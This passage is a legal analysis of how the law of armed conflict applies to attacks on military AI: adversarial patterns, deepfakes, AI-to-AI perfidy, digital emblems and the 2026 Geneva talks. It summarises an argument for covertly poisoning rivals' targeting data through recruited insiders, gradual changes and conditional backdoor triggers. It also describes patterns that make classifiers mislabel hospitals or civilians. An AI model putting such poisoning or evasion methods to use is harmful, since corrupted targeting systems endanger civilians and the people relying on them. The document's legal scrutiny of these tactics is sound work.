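Which side counts as the attacker matters because only the attacker has to verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians. If Southland's banner is a ruse, Southland doesn't have to do either. It must still take constant care to spare civilians under Article 57(1), so it may not use a pattern that will obviously make a drone attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. If Southland is the attacker, Northland must still monitor its drones, make them resistant to tampering and intervene when they endanger civilians. A violation by one side does not release the other from its duties. Kwik worries that each side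 could call the other the attacker, and neither would make the checks.

Hacking is a simpler case. A hacker who takes over a drone and fires it is using it as his own weapon, and the legal duties of an attacker pass to him. The *Oslo Manual*, an influential but non-binding 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, adopts this rule. It extends the rule to an enemy with partial control who chooses what the weapon will hit, or who intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If he can foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate but does not intend it to, the manual suggests that he may have breached Articles 57(1) and 58(c), though the attacker's duties stay with the weapon's user.

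### The test of foreseeable harm

Kwik goes further than the manual. In his view, the maker of a countermeasure becomes the attacker if they can foresee that it will cause death, injury or damage, even if they do not want that result. Kwik applies this test to five strategies.

| What Southland wants Northland's system to do | Is Southland the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Hit Northland's own forces | Yes |
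| Hit civilians | Yes |
| Waste its fire on anything except Southland's forces | Yes, if Southland can foresee violent results |
| Overlook Southland's forces | Usually not, although a broad definition of attack could include serious damage to Northland's military capacity |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | It depends on how clearly Southland can foresee the results |

Britain used something like the third strategy in the Second World War when it fed Germany false intelligence that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to protect its military sites and did not want the houses destroyed. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, calls such a redirection a "parry" and would not hold the defender responsible as an attacker, because the defender isn't using the weapon as his own. Under Kwik's test, someone who played a similar trick on an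 AI system would be the attacker if he could foresee where the shots would go.

He has a practical reason for shifting responsibility. Northland may be unable to detect a faint pattern before its drone fires, so if only Northland has to take precautions, there may be nobody able to take them. Southland at least knows the pattern exists and can choose a time when few civilians are nearby.

Foreseeability is harder to establish for poisoned data. Suppose Southland poisons the data for Northland's targeting system so that it fires more readily, but Northland will not use the system for another month and has not decided where. Kwik considers the harm too uncertain for Southland to count as the attacker, since Southland cannot weigh casualties in an attack that nobody has planned. Southland must still take constant care to spare civilians, and Northland has a month to test the system. Harm from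 a backdoor is easier to foresee, because whoever controls the trigger also controls when and where the error occurs.

This gives a poisoner a reason not to find out how the enemy will use the system, since he can foresee less if he knows less. The duty of constant care only partly closes this legal gap, because it doesn't require him to weigh casualties. The gap should be smaller when the poison targets a particular group. If Southland adds false labels so that a classifier will mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles, it has chosen the victims, even if it doesn't know the date of the first strike. That purpose should be enough to make Southland the attacker.

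That purpose is harder to prove. Kwik would infer it from the technical evidence, arguing that a working backdoor shows somebody wanted its effect. Northland would need to keep good records, because it is probably the only side able to examine the system. But poisoned labels can look like ordinary mistakes, such as the civil defence workers reportedly included among Lavender's examples of Hamas operatives. Kwik accepts that courts may lack evidence and says the test mainly helps armies that want to obey the law and need to know what it requires.

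### Hiding a soldier and marking a hospital

A pattern that hides a soldier from a classifier is much like camouflage. It reduces the violence the enemy's system causes and adds little danger for civilians, so the soldier's army would have few precautions to take even if using the pattern were legally classed as an attack.

The law may treat a pattern worn by soldiers differently if it works by making the enemy's classifier register them as protected. Kwik distinguishes an army that only wants its soldiers to go undetected from one that deliberately produces the label "civilian" or "ICRC personnel". The second more clearly abuses legal protection. But an army whose soldiers wear the pattern usually cannot see the enemy classifier's output and knows only that its soldiers survive. If the classifier sorts everyone into "fighter" or "civilian", the distinction almost disappears, because any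 pattern that prevents the label "fighter" produces the label "civilian".

Another trick is to make a system detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a barracks so that it cancels a strike as disproportionate. This resembles the use of human shields, which Article 51(7) bans. Kwik is inclined to think the trick is not human shielding, because no real civilians are in danger, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

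His examples of false positives are homes, market-goers and villagers, but the test also applies clearly to a hospital. If Southland paints a roof so that Northland's drone will identify the hospital as an ammunition store, Southland is attacking the hospital with Northland's drone. This attack violates Article 51(2), which bans attacks on civilians, and Article 12, which protects medical units. The people responsible may also be guilty of a war crime under Article 85(3)(a). Even if Southland only wants the drone to waste its missiles and doesn't care whether they hit the hospital or a field, it is still the attacker as long as it can foresee that they may hit the hospital. Northland must still verify the target, for example by checking the drone's output against a list of hospitals.

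In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, Kwik imagines a similar case. An army gives villagers turtle figurines that an occupier's automated guns mistake for rifles, and the guns kill dozens of people. Handing out the turtles would be an attack on civilians. Kwik writes that this could happen with existing technology. That claim goes beyond the published evidence, because the researchers who made the real turtle knew everything about the classifier, while his imaginary attackers would have to fool a system they couldn't inspect, and do it in a street.

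A decision-support system adds another person, the operator, to the causal chain. Poisoned advice harms civilians only if the operator follows it, so the Lieber Institute article examines whether following it was reasonable and whether the poisoner could foresee that the operator would. In experiments, people often accepted wrong advice from machines. This finding makes it easier to argue that the poisoner could foresee the operator's reliance on the advice, and harder for an army to claim that a hurried human check was an adequate precaution.

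A test based on foreseeable harm is even harder to apply to swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves. If Southland slips a drone into Northland's swarm and sends false messages, both sides may be unable to predict what the swarm will do. It is then unclear under the test who is responsible.

### The case for poisoning an enemy's AI

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of its rivals' military AI. He would do this under Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action (operations that the government does not acknowledge) if the president approves it and notifies Congress. The work could begin in peacetime. In one of his examples, an enemy's drones learn to misidentify American vehicles.

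Conti argues that poisoning data is cheap compared with the cost of finding it, and that an enemy that stops trusting its software may return to slower human decisions. He considers recruiting an engineer who works on the enemy's system the most reliable method, but also the hardest and riskiest. He also suggests gradual poisoning through small changes, and backdoors that respond only in certain conditions. He warns that rivals can do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data.

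Conti would apply the principles of the law of armed conflict to a covert operation in peacetime as a matter of policy, by choosing only military systems as targets, seeking a definite military advantage and avoiding excessive harm to civilians. He does not claim that the law binds such an operation.

One objection to poisoning is that a corrupted model may attack civilians. Conti accepts that poisoning could cause a weapon to misfire or misidentify something, and he proposes designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He says the aim is controlled degradation, not indiscriminate malfunction. But he expects some enemies to keep using a damaged system, and he counts their misfires among the benefits to the United States. The poisoner does not control where a misfire lands, and so cannot control whether it harms civilians.

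Experiments suggest that narrow triggers are hard to plant without control of the whole training process. The street-sign backdoor was planted with such control. A recruited engineer might therefore achieve the precision that Conti's legal argument requires, but an outsider who spreads corrupted images probably could not.

Even a successful backdoor could endanger civilians indirectly. If Northland's drones keep failing to detect vehicles, Northland may lower the threshold for classifying something as a target, which would produce more false positives. Northland would be responsible for that choice, but an experienced data poisoner might well foresee it.

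The timing of the poisoning also leaves a gap in the law. If an intelligence service poisons training data in peacetime, the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. If the resulting system kills civilians in a war years later, the harm may be too distant for the poisoning to count as an attack under Kwik's test. Conti's voluntary restraint would then be the main protection for those civilians.

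Poisoned data can also spread to civilian systems. Conti says that planners should avoid systems that support civilian infrastructure, and he concedes that poisoning could weaken trust in AI around the world. He considers poisoning justified by the need to protect the country and its troops, as long as there is legal and ethical oversight. This justification leaves open how to contain the poisoned data. Data that a recruited engineer corrupts inside a military laboratory may stay there, but anyone can download a public dataset, so corrupting one to harm an army also puts at risk any civilian companies that train on it.

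A narrow trigger would again reduce the danger, because a false label that appears only beside one army's vehicle markings would seldom affect a delivery robot or a driverless car. Mislabelled pictures of white vans could affect both. If such poisoning counted as an attack, Article 51(4)(c) of Additional Protocol I would be relevant, since it bans methods whose effects an army cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

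The legal case for poisoning training data is fairly strong when an insider plants a narrow backdoor that stops a weapon from firing, but weak when an army corrupts public data or tries to make an enemy's weapons generally less accurate.

### Deepfakes and perfidy

A deepfake is perfidious only if it falsely indicates that someone has legal protection and its maker uses that deception to kill, injure or capture somebody. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. A false order like this is probably a ruse, because it does not claim that anyone has legal protection. But if fighters fake a video of their comrades surrendering and use it to lure enemy soldiers into the open and shoot them, they commit perfidy.

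Perfidy involves falsely claiming protection, as when a deepfake makes a fighter look like a civilian, so a deepfake that makes a civilian look like a fighter isn't perfidy. By Kwik's reasoning, however, a forger who intends an army to attack that civilian would be responsible for an attack on civilians.

Perfidy still matters for false positives, because an army that often meets faked protection may stop respecting genuine ambulances and white flags.

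### When a machine is the one deceived

Article 37(1) describes a deception that leads the adversary "to believe" that someone has protection, but classifiers do not believe anything. Kwik (2024) preferred to apply Article 37(1) only when the deception reaches a human, such as an operator who cancels a strike because of a false label.

He has since argued for a broader reading, with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian identification codes and moves like a medical evacuation. The defenders' software labels the convoy as medical and withholds fire. The convoy then launches attack drones that kill some of the defenders.

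Under one proposal, AI-to-AI perfidy occurs when someone deliberately simulates protected status, designs the deception for the enemy's AI, causes that AI to show the restraint the law requires, and exploits that restraint to harm people. The intent must come from the humans who designed or directed the deceiving system. The proposal leaves open what to do about a system that discovers such a tactic by itself.

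White, Kwik and Velenczei mainly argue that Article 37 exists to keep signals of protection reliable, so it should not matter whether a person or a machine acts on the signal. Otherwise an army that programs its weapons to spare ambulances becomes easier to attack than one that does not. They call this a compliance paradox and warn that it could lead states to make their systems disregard protective signals.

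This reasoning is persuasive for false medical codes, whose meaning both sides recognise. It is less certain for a pattern that looks like random noise but happens to produce the label "medical convoy". White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat that as perfidy too if the designer wanted the label and meant to exploit it. A court would need proof of both, perhaps from training records that the designer's government keeps secret. It would also have to distinguish perfidy from lawful electronic warfare, which often uses misleading signals.

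### Protective emblems that machines can read

Annex I to the Protocol already lets medical units identify themselves with a flashing blue light, radio signals and electronic identification. They may also make the emblem from materials that sensors can detect. These provisions predate modern image classifiers, but they give states a basis for adding other machine-readable signs, such as the proposed emblem that works across several frequencies.

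The ICRC has also been developing a digital emblem, mainly to identify the computer systems of hospitals and aid organisations to hackers. In ADEM, a design from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, a hospital's server sends a digitally signed statement that it is protected, and the software that receives it checks which authorities vouch for the hospital. Military hackers would avoid a check that exposed them, so ADEM lets software make the check without revealing that it is looking for a target.

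Anyone with a printer can copy an unsigned pattern, but a digital signature is very hard to forge. Fighters could still steal a signing key or persuade a friendly authority to vouch for them. They could also record an ambulance's signal and replay it from an armed truck, unless the signal changes with time and place. Even a valid signature cannot show that an ambulance is carrying patients rather than ammunition.

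Ignoring every emblem because some are false would be worse for civilians. If fighters misuse the emblem on two out of 100 vehicles, a system that disregards all emblems removes this safeguard from the 98 genuine medical vehicles. Systems must also not treat a missing emblem as evidence that someone is a fighter. The emblem makes protection visible but doesn't create it, and most civilians never have one. A hospital may choose not to reveal its location to an enemy it does not trust.

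### Weapon reviews and official guidance

Article 36 requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to check whether international law would ban it in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States also reviews its weapons, although it has not ratified the Protocol.

How thoroughly such a review must consider manipulation is unsettled. White, Kwik and Velenczei raise the question but do not answer it. A state that expects an enemy to use printed patterns or false signals could hardly judge a classifier's normal use without testing it against them. Because a classifier's results can change a lot between versions, reviewers would also need to specify when a software update requires a new review. States disagree about whether decision-support software is a "means or method of warfare",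 but their duty to verify targets applies either way.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of American autonomous weapons, including against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. Developers must test a system again after significant changes, and some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The defence authorisation act for 2026 also instructs the Pentagon to set AI suppliers security requirements that address data poisoning and tampering. Neither the directive nor the act sets an acceptable rate of false positives.

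In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It advises developers to use reliable sources, record where data came from, and check its integrity with cryptographic fingerprints. It also recommends digitally signing authorised changes, limiting who can alter the data, and assessing risks regularly. Its intended readers include defence contractors, but the guidance is not binding.

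NIST's 2025 taxonomy is also voluntary. It describes defences against poisoning and evasion and stresses their limits. Fingerprints do not help with pictures that were false from the start, so an army that followed the guidance would still need to test its system on the groups an enemy might choose.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The experts may also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack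 of binding treaty* (2026). The conference did not order negotiations on a binding treaty.

That was much less than many states had wanted. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations, and most parties supported binding rules. The United States and Russia opposed them, and the delegates dropped the word "negotiate" after some objected, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported the month before.

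The experts start from a report that the previous group finished in September. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it would restrict systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An agreement that required traceability could help investigators determine whether manipulated data had caused a weapon to fail.

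The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so an agreement would probably not cover a decision-support system like Maven. The existing rules would still apply to a false record like the one behind the Minab strike.
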